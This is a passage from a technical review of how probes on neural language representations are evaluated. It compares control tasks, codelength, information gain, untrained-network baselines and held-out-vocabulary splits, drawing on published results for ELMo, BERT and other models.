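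This kind of tuning still has a legitimate use. A probe with 10 hidden units is worse at memorizing random tags, so its 97.2 percent accuracy on real tags is better evidence that it didn't need to memorize them. But the researcher chose the probe's settings to get high selectivity, so they can't present that selectivity as an independent result. Comparing a tuned probe on one layer with an untuned probe on another would be worse, because the tuning alone could produce the difference.

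Voita and Titov also object that tuning doesn't help to rank layers by accuracy. They cite Hewitt and Liang's scores of 97.3 and 97.0 percent for layers 1 and 2 as coming from a tuned probe, but Hewitt and Liang obtained those scores with default settings. Voita and Titov's own results are better evidence, since a probe with two hidden layers of 50 units scores 97.6 percent on layer 1 and 97.0 percent on layer 2, still less than a point apart.

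### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov's remedy is to replace accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits this takes. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability *p*, sending that tag takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 0.01 bits when *p* is 99 percent, 1 bit when it is one half, and about 5.5 bits for a blind guess among 45 tags.

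The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so a fair count has to include the cost of the probe as well. In the *online code*, the receiver trains an identical probe from the labels that have already arrived:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the form of the probe, its starting weights and the training procedure. Both have all the vectors, but only the sender has the labels.
2. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe, treating all 45 tags as equally likely. This is about 950 labels and costs about 5,200 bits.
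3. Both sides train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, which brings the total to 0.2 percent of the data.
4. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They repeat this with blocks that roughly double in size, until a probe trained on half of the data encodes the other half.

If *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* the number of possible labels, *S* the number of blocks, and *pᵢ* the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, the total is

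*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels in block *i* + 1 | their vectors),

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. The formula has no separate term for the size of the probe. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, and those bad predictions make the code longer. Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different codelengths.

These are the results for the default probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

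| Representation | Real tags (kbits) | Random tags (kbits) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 173 | 302 | −2.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 96 | 515 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 115 | 717 | 7.9 |

On layer 1, each real tag takes about a tenth of a bit to encode, and each random tag takes a little over half a bit. Accuracy on the two tasks differs by only 5.6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits because the probe learns them more slowly.

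Voita and Titov check this with a second method, the *variational code*, which transmits the probe along with the labels. Training balances the bits needed to describe the weights against the bits needed to encode the labels, and removes units that don't save more bits than they use. The totals on layer 1 are similar to the first method's, at 85 kbits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training left 55 and 35 inputs to its last two sets of weights for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones, so the method finds a small probe without a manual search.

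Layer 1 ranks first by codelength because its real tags take the fewest bits to send, but layer 2 ranks first by selectivity. The measures disagree because selectivity is also higher when a layer makes random tags harder to learn, while Voita and Titov rank layers by the real tags alone. The switch from accuracy to bits doesn't explain the disagreement, since subtracting the codelength of the real tags from that of the random tags gives 129, 419 and 602 kbits, with layer 2 again first.

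Codelength on the real tags is also much steadier across the ten settings. It stays between 87 and 96 kbits for layer 1, between 107 and 116 for layer 2 and between 163 and 173 for layer 0. These ranges don't overlap, so codelength would rank the layers correctly even if the figures came from papers that used different probes from this set. Voita and Titov also found that the order held across five random seeds.

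On the control task, however, codelength varies with the probe, from 477 to 790 kbits for layer 1's random tags. Any measure that includes the control, whether in bits or points, is affected by that variation. The layers' ranges of raw accuracy on real tags don't overlap across the ten settings either, so codelength's main advantage over accuracy is that its margins between layers are too wide for a change of seed to reverse.

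Codelength is better suited than selectivity to choosing a probe's size. For probes with two hidden layers, trained on layer 1, the codelength of the real tags is 96 kbits at 1,000 units, 91 at 250 and 100, and 93 at 50. The shortest code can come from a probe of intermediate size because a probe that is too large learns slowly and one that is too small predicts less well. Selectivity has no such turning point between 50 and 1,000 units.

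### Is codelength always correct?

Voita and Titov compare the two tasks on layer 0, calling a measure correct when the real tags get a better score than the random ones. They state that accuracy is wrong for eight of their ten settings, while codelength "is always correct". Accuracy is wrong in this sense whenever selectivity is negative.

On layer 0, where the vectors contain nothing about the sentence, random tags can be easier to predict than real ones, and accuracy correctly reflects this. Yet the test assumes that real tags must be easier for every representation, which is what it's supposed to establish. Codelength measures something different, the number of bits needed to learn and transmit the labels.

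Even on its own terms, the claim depends on the amount of data. Suppose a text has only 1,000 word types, each with one fixed vector. An efficient learner pays about 5.5 bits for each word's random tag the first time it sees the word and almost nothing afterward, or 5,500 bits in all. The real tags follow patterns, so suppose that learning them costs only 1,000 bits. But the vectors contain nothing about the sentence, so each token also costs 0.15 bits that no amount of learning can remove. The cost of *n* real tags is then

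1,000 + 0.15*n*.

At 10,000 tokens, the real tags have a codelength of 2,500 bits, shorter than that of the random tags. At 30,000 tokens, the two codelengths are equal. At 100,000, the real tags take 16,000 bits, almost three times as many as the random ones. The order reverses as the number of tokens grows, even though the vectors and both sets of labels follow the same rules throughout.

In real text, new words keep appearing, and each one brings another random tag, which delays the crossover. But new words become rarer as the text gets longer, while the uncertainty in the real tags remains. Voita and Titov's default probe already gets more random tags right than real ones on layer 0. Its advantage of 129 kbits for the real tags would probably shrink with more text.

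Codelength also shares a limit with accuracy and selectivity. A short code means the probe found a regularity quickly, but the probe may have learned a simple rule of its own, such as one based on spelling.

### Later criticism of codelength

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, mainly criticize codelength for depending on dataset size. They point out that codelength adds up a probe's losses at every stage of training, and that it grows without limit as the dataset grows if the vectors leave the labels uncertain. A representation that helps a probe learn quickly but imperfectly will rank first on a small dataset but not on a large one.

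In their theoretical example, which of two representations is better depends on the number of training examples. Each input is a string of *d* bits, and its label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd. The first representation is the label itself, randomly flipped some of the time. A probe can use it immediately, but the flips limit its accuracy. The second is the original string. It is of little use at first, but soon after *d* examples a suitable learner can work out the hidden positions exactly and make no more mistakes.

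Whitney and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the same kind of probe. Their results use a different unit from the kbits above, so only the order within each row matters.

| Labeled words | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,648 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 goes from best to worst as the dataset grows. Layer 1 stays ahead of layer 2 at both sizes, though by less than 1 percent at 461 words, which supports the preference Voita and Titov found. Whitney and colleagues also warn that codelength on a small dataset can vary widely with the order of the examples. Voita and Titov used about 950,000 training labels, so the steadiness they report may not carry over to a study with a few hundred.

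They propose that researchers first decide what loss ε counts as solving the task, then measure what it takes to get there. If *L*(*i*) is the probe's expected loss after *i* examples, one measure is the smallest *i* at which *L*(*i*) is no more than ε. The other, surplus description length, counts only the loss above the target:

Σ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε).

With a target loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 labeled words and layer 2 needed all 474,838. Layer 0 never reached the target. With only 461 words, no layer reached it, so the method reports that there isn't enough data instead of picking a best layer. That is an improvement, but the ranking can still depend on the target. Layer 0 has the shortest code at 461 words, so its loss must have been lower than layer 1's at some earlier point. If the target were set at that loss, layer 0 would reach it first. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge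 that their measures also depend on the choice of probe.

*Pareto Probing* raises a different problem, which mainly affects the variational code. To calculate how many bits are needed to encode a probe's weights, a researcher must first choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Weights that are more likely under the prior take fewer bits. Pimentel and colleagues show that one prior for a linear probe amounts to a penalty on the size of its weight matrix, and they warn that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favor certain probes. The online code avoids this problem because it uses only the probe's predictions. Pimentel and colleagues instead propose reporting accuracy against complexity for many probes.

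Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, question using one probe for every representation. They argue that control tasks and codelength are tools for comparing probes, and that representations should be compared using the best probe for each. They choose that probe by its *evidence*, the probability it gives to the full set of correct labels, averaged over the prior on its weights. Evidence is low for a probe that is too simple and for one flexible enough to fit many other sets of labels equally well.

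Evidence is closely related to codelength. The probability of a whole list of labels is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

−log₂ *p*(*y*₁, …, *yₙ*) = −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁).

Immer and colleagues' measure is an online code with one label per block, so their main change is to let the probe vary. They considered linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with different amounts of weight decay. The best probe usually had a hidden layer for trained vectors on word-level tasks, but it was always linear for vectors drawn entirely at random, probably because there was nothing to learn beyond the most common label. They also found that a linear probe on BERT overfitted German parts of speech without enough weight decay, so a linear probe's settings still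 have to be chosen.

Voita and Titov's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. The shortest online codes across the ten settings are 163 kbits for layer 0, 87 for layer 1 and 107 for layer 2, so layer 1 still has the shortest code when each layer has its best probe. Applying the same rule to selectivity gives 1.0, 15.6 and 22.2 points, so layer 2 still has the highest selectivity.

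## Comparing with a weaker representation instead of random labels

Selectivity keeps the representation and replaces the real labels with random ones. An alternative is to keep the real labels and train a second probe on a weaker representation, such as a vector that identifies the word but contains nothing about the sentence around it. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the full representation added little. The researcher doesn't need to invent a control task, but has to decide what the weaker representation should leave out.

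### Information gain

Pimentel and colleagues objected that random labels remove ambiguity. They proposed this comparison as a replacement and expressed it in bits. They start from the mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*), which is how much a word's vector *R* reduces the uncertainty about its tag *T*. For English, that uncertainty falls from *H*(*T*) = 3.61 bits to *H*(*T* | *R*), which depends on the vector.

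A control function *c* takes the vector and returns something that contains less. Pimentel and colleagues use functions that work out which word the vector belongs to and then look up a fixed vector for that word, so everything about the sentence disappears. Processing a vector can lose information but can't create it, so *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) is never larger than *I*(*T*; *R*). They call the difference the gain:

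gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

In practice, the researcher knows which word each token is and can look up its fixed vector. They train one probe on the fixed vectors and another on the full ones, then subtract the second probe's loss from the first's.

Pimentel and colleagues tried two kinds of fixed vector. One-hot vectors say only which word it is. In fastText, an older method, each word gets a vector computed from its spelling and from the company it keeps in a large body of unlabeled text. The full representation came from multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages. These are the English results:

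| Probe's input | Uncertainty left (bits) | BERT's gain over it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot vectors | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| fastText vectors | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.23 | |

BERT's gain over the one-hot baseline is two and a half times its gain over the fastText baseline. The two baselines contain the same information, because each gives every word its own vector, from which an ideal predictor could identify the word. The true gains are therefore equal, and the 0.25-bit difference comes from what the probes learned. Words that people use alike have similar fastText vectors, so a probe can apply what it learned about "walked" to "talked". With one-hot vectors, it has to learn every word separately and learns nothing about words missing from its training text.

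A probe on one-hot vectors can only store something for each word, so its loss directly measures how well memorization works on the *real* tags, including those of words that can take more than one tag. Selectivity estimates this indirectly, from random tags. If the one-hot probe memorized as well as it could, the 0.41 bits that BERT adds can't come from memorized word labels. But this gain doesn't show where the other 2.97 bits come from. The probe on BERT may have read them from the vector, or it may have recognized the word and memorized its usual tag, as the one-hot probe did.

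### Negative gains in six languages

Pimentel and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten more languages.

| Language | Training words | Gain over fastText (bits) | Gain over one-hot (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 |
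| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT beats one-hot vectors in all eleven languages but beats fastText in only five. In the other six, the estimated gain over fastText is negative, though only slightly for Telugu. The true gain can't be negative, because the full BERT vector already determines the word.

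The explanation is that no probe is perfect. Each loss includes that probe's shortfall *K* from an ideal predictor, so subtracting one loss from the other gives

estimated gain = true gain + *K*(fastText) − *K*(BERT).

In Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors must have missed at least 0.13 bits more information than the probe on fastText's, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes of varying size for each estimate and kept the one that did best on separate validation text.

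A shortage of labeled text can't be the whole reason, since Marathi has the least training data and a clearly positive gain, while Finnish has over fifty times as much and a negative gain. The two models' own training probably matters too, because each language had its own fastText vectors, while multilingual BERT divided its capacity among many languages. In theory a control function only removes information from BERT's vector, but in practice looking up a fastText vector also adds what a second model learned from its own training text, which the probe on BERT doesn't have.

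The results are more favorable to BERT on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its head. The gain over fastText is positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. This reflects the fact that knowing the sentence helps more on this task. Selectivity can instead fall for properties that depend on the sentence, as it did when it turned negative for a word's depth in the grammatical tree.

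### What a perfect probe would measure

It might seem that better probes would solve the problem by making both shortfalls vanish. But as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT, because it could recover the whole sentence from a token's vector. *I*(*T*; *R*) is therefore equal to *I*(*T*; *S*), where *S* is the sentence with the token's position marked. Removing the context leaves only the word *W*, so the true gain is

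*I*(*T*; *S*) − *I*(*T*; *W*).

This is how much information a sentence adds about a word's tag once we know the word, and it is a fact about English or Turkish. The same argument applies to any network that gives different sentences different vectors, including one with random weights.

The argument is valid, but few people who train probes want to know what an ideal predictor could work out. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the readable one. Similarly, a network can take a property of a sentence that was hard to extract and make it easy to extract. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing."

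They replace it with usable information, which allows only predictors from a chosen family *V*, such as linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach:

*H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(*T* | *R*).

Processing can increase usable information, so a network's representation can contain more of it than the input does, but the researcher has to choose the family. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property, and make no claim about which family is correct.

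*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the perfect-probe argument, which both researchers had helped make a year earlier. They write that the earlier analysis applied only with unlimited data, when pretrained vectors serve no purpose. They limit the number of labeled examples instead of the type of probe, and plot how much information a probe extracts as that number grows. Their measure can be negative. With few examples labeled for dependency relations, probes on BERT and similar models overfitted and predicted worse than they would have from label frequencies alone. A negative gain over fastText can likewise be understood as correctly showing that a learner with this much labeled Turkish gets more out of fastText.

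Their curves also show the effect of memorization. One baseline gave each word a fixed random vector, which a probe can use only by memorizing what it learns about that word. In English, the curve for random vectors starts far below the one for fastText and slowly approaches it as the number of labels grows. The strength of such a baseline therefore depends on how much labeled text the probe receives, and a gain over it means little unless the researcher reports that amount.

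### Giving the probe both representations

Subtracting the losses of two separate probes can also miss information that a layer adds to a weaker representation. Suppose a layer marks a word's part of speech only where it differs from the word's usual one, so that it marks "love" as a verb but contains nothing about "table". Most words have their usual tag, so a probe on this layer does worse than a probe on plain word vectors. The estimated gain is therefore negative, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

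Hewitt and colleagues solve this by comparing two probes, one given the word vector joined to the layer's vector and the other given the word vector joined to zeros. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds, so a layer is not penalized for lacking information that the word vector already provides. They tested linear probes on ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table shows the information each layer adds, in bits.

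| Property | Separate probes: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Joint input: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (detailed English tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 of ELMo owes its higher accuracy to word identity. They were largely right about parts of speech, since most of the gap between the layers on the detailed tags disappears once both probes have the word vector. But layer 2 still does not beat layer 1 on any of these properties, so its much higher selectivity is not evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

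In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, separate probes suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the upper layers. With the joint input, only the information already present in the word vectors faded, and the rest remained available much deeper into the network. The choice of method did not change RoBERTa's results for named entities or sentiment.

The joint input also controls for memorization better than two separate probes, because both probes can now store labels by recognizing the word vector. The control is incomplete because a linear probe on ELMo's word vectors can't store a separate label for every word, and a second vector that also identifies the word gives it more capacity to do so. Using one-hot vectors as the baseline would close this gap, because even a linear probe can use them to store a label for each training word. The layer could then improve predictions for training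 words only through the context, though that would still include any combinations of neighboring words that the probe had memorized.

Since the result depends so much on the baseline, researchers need a reason for choosing one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes choosing a baseline, or floor, according to the scientific question. The floor is an explicitly stated set of information that the representation has to improve on. The paper also uses a ceiling, which is the best prediction the full input allows. If the ceiling is only slightly above a high floor, a small gain may be most of the improvement possible.

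### Are selectivity and gain equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that it doesn't matter much whether a researcher randomizes the labels or the representation. To compare the two methods, they first restate selectivity as a difference in loss. If *L* is the random label, each loss again consists of a true uncertainty and a shortfall, which gives

loss on random labels − loss on real labels = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*L*; *R*) + *H*(*L*) − *H*(*T*) + *K*(random labels) − *K*(real labels).

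The corresponding expression for the gain is

estimated gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) + *K*(stripped vectors) − *K*(full vectors).

They assume that the random labels are independent of the representation, so *I*(*L*; *R*) is zero. Because *H*(*L*) and *H*(*T*) don't depend on the probe, each method's error is then the difference between two shortfalls, plus a constant. They also assume that the stripped vectors contain nothing about the real tags, and that probes with the same settings fit the real task equally well in both experiments. Under these assumptions, the two errors differ only by terms that involve the label distributions and how well the control probes fit them, and they call the methods equivalent.

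Neither independence assumption holds for the controls used in practice. A vector that identifies the word also determines its random label, so *I*(*L*; *R*) is as large as it can be. With perfect probes, the loss on the random labels would be zero, so selectivity measured in bits could never be positive. The gain, however, could never be negative with such probes. The stripped vectors contain a lot of information about the real tags, since fastText reduces the uncertainty about English tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

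Both independence assumptions would hold if every *token* received its own random label or random vector. The methods would then agree, but neither would test memorization.

The experiments also provide weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the results by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish.

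Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless write that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations between them are about as high as those between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion. The accuracy-loss correlations range from 0.06 to 0.18, so the comparison shows only that switching between accuracy and loss also changes the rankings a lot. Many of the 10,000 settings probably scored almost the same, which would lower all of these correlations, and the broad trends did match. For example, both criteria favored one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units over still simpler probes. But a researcher who picked the single best probe by one criterion could easily have picked a different one by the other. Belinkov's survey reports that the two are "almost equivalent" in theory and in practice, which is more than the evidence supports.

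Even if the gain and selectivity were equivalent, that would not defend selectivity, because the two would share every fault. Zhu and Rudzicz do show that the gain shares one of selectivity's faults. Each is the difference between the losses of two imperfect probes, and nobody can measure how imperfect either probe is, so both criteria can change with the probes' settings. The gain does avoid the problems that come from arbitrary labels, such as the loss of ambiguity.

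### Networks that have learned nothing

A network of the same design with random weights also provides a weaker representation. Zhang and Bowman used this baseline before control tasks existed. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, froze them, and trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to tag *Wall Street Journal* text. The table compares the best layer of their best language model with the best recurrent layer of an untrained network and with a baseline that assigns each word its usual tag.

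| Labeled text for the probe | Usual tag (%) | Untrained network (%) | Trained language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1 percent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The untrained network comes within about three points of a model trained on 63 million sentences when all the labels are used, but is 20 points behind with 1 percent of them. On a harder task with 1,327 possible tags, the gap also grows, from about 8 points to 22.

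Using fewer labels even changed which network scored higher. The best recurrent layer of a trained autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input sentence, scored 92.4 percent with all the labels, below the untrained network. With 1 percent of the labels, it scored 81.4 percent, well above the untrained network.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with plenty of labels memorizes which tags go with which configurations of neighboring words. This fits their finding that probes identify nearby words best from untrained networks. It would also explain how the untrained network, which has learned nothing about grammar, beats the table of usual tags by four points. Hewitt and Liang's control task can't detect this kind of memorization because it gives a word the same random label whatever its neighbors are.

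An untrained baseline therefore shows how accurate a probe can be without the network's training. If the baseline's accuracy is high, accuracy on the trained network is poor evidence that the network learned the property. The 20-point gap with few labels is much better evidence, because the probe had little opportunity to memorize.

But the baseline can't show how much the probe on the trained network memorized, because training changes how easily a probe can recognize words. If words are easier to recognize in the untrained network, the probe can memorize more there, and subtracting its score removes too much. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) warns about this risk. Its probes for grammatical features averaged 90.4 percent on the trained model, 73.5 percent with random layers and 67.0 percent with everything random. Always guessing the most common answer scored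 41.0 percent. The trained model's advantage is 49 points over guessing but only 17 over random layers, and part of the difference between those two advantages may come from memorization that the probe on the trained model didn't need.

Comparing with a weaker representation can also understate how much a probe memorizes. In *Probing via Prompting*, ordinary probes memorized random tags less well on the reset GPT-2 than on the trained one, where the words were easier to recognize. A low score on such a baseline therefore doesn't rule out memorization on the trained model.

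More recent work uses untrained networks as a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted, with better than trivial accuracy, whether film reviews were positive. It recommends comparing a result with the same analysis of randomized networks, and reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

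It also lists several ways to randomize, such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint, each of which tests a different explanation. For example, resetting the upper layers while keeping the trained word vectors tests whether the property was already available from the words. A trained network that beats all of these baselines has evidently gained something from its training. The probe's score may still include memorized labels, because most words in the test text also occurred in the probe's training text.

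## Testing the probe on words it has never seen

Researchers can remove this overlap with a held-out-vocabulary split, in which no word type in the test set occurs in the probe's training set. Labels the probe has memorized for individual words then do not help it on the test set.

1. List all the word types in the labeled text, after deciding whether forms such as "Walk" and "walk" count as one type.
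2. Divide the list at random, for example into halves.
3. Run whole sentences through the network as usual. Train the probe only on tokens whose type is in one half, and test it only on tokens whose type is in the other.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and average the scores.

The split limits only which words the probe is trained on. The network still processes every word of every sentence, and its own training text may have included all of those words.

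Under this split, every test word is unfamiliar, so a look-up table of each word's usual tag can only give the most common label, on random labels and real tags alike. No probe of any size can beat chance on the random labels, just as when every input has its own random label. Hewitt and Liang described this ceiling, which is higher when some test words also appear in training.

A control task therefore adds only noise here. If "the" makes up a tenth of the test tokens, a probe that always predicts the most common label gains ten percentage points on the control when "the" happens to be assigned that label. With *R*² as the metric, subtracting the control score can even inflate the result, as it did for Wang and colleagues' word sequences.

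The split can also distinguish the two toy networks with a selectivity of 0, one with one-hot vectors and one whose vectors mark both the word and its part of speech. Suppose a probe is trained on "cat" and "run" and tested on "dog" and "sing". With one-hot vectors, the probe has learned nothing about the positions for "dog" and "sing", so it can do no better than chance. With the other vectors, it can use the numbers that mark nouns and verbs, so it labels both words correctly.

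### A French vocabulary cut in half

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, used such a split a year before control tasks appeared. They trained networks to translate French into Italian, German or English, then tested whether the networks' vectors contained the gender and number of nouns and adjectives and the tense of verbs. They trained linear probes on either the word vectors, which don't depend on context, or the output of the last recurrent layer. For each property they left out ambiguous words, so every remaining word had a single correct label, and a look-up table would have been right on every word in the probe's training set.

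Bisazza and Tump discovered how serious memorization was by giving a meaningless yes-or-no property to a random half of the vocabulary. A linear probe predicted it from the word vectors with 86 percent accuracy, and a nonlinear probe with 98 percent. This was effectively a control task, though they didn't call it one. They then divided the 30,000-word vocabulary into two sets of 15,000, one for training and one for testing, instead of subtracting the control score from the score on the real task. They did this five times and averaged the results.

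Probes on the word vectors did no better on new words than always guessing the most common answer, for any of the three properties. Probes on the recurrent layer did clearly better than guessing on all three. The vectors of frequent words did no better, so the rarity of some words, which occurred as few as ten times in the data, does not seem to explain the poor results for word vectors.

The positive result does not prove that the network worked out each noun's gender. In "la pomme" ("the apple"), the article "la" marks the noun as feminine, and the probe may have detected a trace of it in the noun's vector. Comparing the translation networks gives better evidence. Probes for gender were most accurate when the network translated into Italian, where a noun's gender often matches the French, and least accurate for English, which has almost no grammatical gender. Accuracy fell sharply when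 Bisazza and Tump removed gender marking from the Italian. The French sentences were the same each time, so the difference must come from what each network learned to preserve.

### Repeated items in edge-probing datasets

In edge probing, a probe labels a stretch of text, or the relation between two stretches, from the network's vectors for them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge probing datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. They removed the test items that a probe could answer by exact memorization and tested the same probes on the rest without retraining.

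They compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. They published the accuracy on the remaining items and the percentage by which it had fallen, which together give the original accuracy. These are results for a probe with one hidden layer:

| Task | Items removed (%) | Trained, all items (%) | Random, all items (%) | Trained, remaining items (%) | Random, remaining items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
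| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62.2 | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4 | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

Removing repeated items increases the trained network's lead over the random one from 14.2 to 35.5 points on parts of speech and from 11.9 to 29.3 points on named entities. The random network's respectable scores evidently depended heavily on those items. Where only 3.4 percent of the items were repeated, removing them changed almost nothing.

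The lead shrinks slightly on the task of deciding whether two words are linked, although two-thirds of the items were repeats. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found the same pattern on a second dataset for this task, and neither dataset size nor the number of labels explains it. For tasks about pairs, removing repeated items is also a weaker test than holding out words, because a new pair can consist of two familiar words.

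Their statement that the removed items had only one label in the training data can't be quite right. More than half of *Wall Street Journal* tokens belong to words that can take more than one tag, so 97.1 percent of the Penn Treebank's test tokens can't be unambiguous. The figure looks more like the share of test tokens whose word occurs in the training data. If so, the filtered part-of-speech test is very close to a held-out-vocabulary test.

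The remaining 1,600 or so tokens are words missing from a training set of 950,000 tokens, so they are mostly rare, and many will be names or numbers. The trained network's fall from 97.1 to 84.3 percent may mean that the probe had memorized some common words, or that rare words are harder to tag. Dividing the vocabulary at random makes the comparison fairer because it puts common words in the test set too.

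Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that description-length probes may be unnecessary on large datasets, since ordinary accuracy separates trained from random networks once the repeated items are gone. Their results support this for most of the datasets. But telling a trained network from a random one is easy, and the results don't show that accuracy can replace description length for comparing two layers of the same network.

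### Counting letters in new words

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* relies on a held-out vocabulary and rejects control tasks as unsuited to its question. The study tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3, all equally common, and the models were right only about as often as a random guess. The study then used linear probes to test whether the models' vectors nevertheless contained the correct number.

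For each letter, the researchers took 1,000 words from Wiktionary that don't contain it, 1,000 that contain it once, 1,000 that contain it twice, and so on until they ran out of words. They used 70 percent of the words for training, 15 percent for tuning and 15 percent for testing, and no word appeared in more than one part.

At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80 percent accurate in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letters in a single token exceeded 90 percent in the early layers. Accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. The study concludes that the models often compute the right count internally and that the last layers then suppress it.

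An appendix argues that the split makes memorization "structurally impossible". This is true of whole words, but language models break many words into pieces, and a new word may consist entirely of pieces the probe saw in training. The single-token probes were trained and tested on different tokens. The whole-word probes were trained and tested on different words, but those words could share pieces, including the last piece, whose vector the probe read.

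Suppose a tokenizer splits "kindness" and "darkness" so that both end in the piece "ness". A probe that counts the letter *s* can store a count of two for "ness" when it trains on "kindness", and will then be right about "darkness". A probe can also add up stored counts for a combination of pieces it has never seen, so the study's defense that each test word is a new combination doesn't rule out memorization. For example, if "unkindness" is split into "un", "kind" and "ness", a probe that has stored a count of one *n* for each piece from other words only has to add them to get 3.

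A linear probe can do this addition if the last piece's vector still identifies the earlier pieces. Let *s* be the sum of the stored counts. The probe gives each possible answer *c* the score

*cs* − *c*²/2,

which is highest when *c* = *s*. The probes in this study had no constant terms, so the *c*²/2 would have to come from some part of the vector that hardly varies between words.

A researcher could still build a control task for unseen words by giving every piece a random number from 0 to 2 and labeling each word with the sum for its pieces. The test words would be new, but their pieces would also appear in the training words, so the probe could beat chance by memorizing each piece's number. If it scored well on this control, its accuracy on the real counts would be weak evidence of anything beyond stored letter counts.

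The appendix also says that a linear probe has the lowest possible capacity to memorize. That is little reassurance, since a linear probe on ELMo's first layer learned 71.2 percent of the random tags. The single-token results are better evidence, because the probe had no stored counts for the test tokens. But a model's vocabulary often has separate tokens for "apple", "Apple" and "apple" with a space in front, and the study doesn't mention keeping such variants on the same side of the split.

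### Shared endings and similar meanings

Information can also pass from familiar words to unfamiliar ones in other ways. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), which probes token vectors for spelling, deals with two of them. Its least strict split only keeps the test tokens out of training. A stricter one also removes the 20 tokens whose vectors are most similar to each test token's. The strictest also removes every token that shares a dictionary form with a test token, so if "diving" is in the test set, "diver" can't be in the training set.

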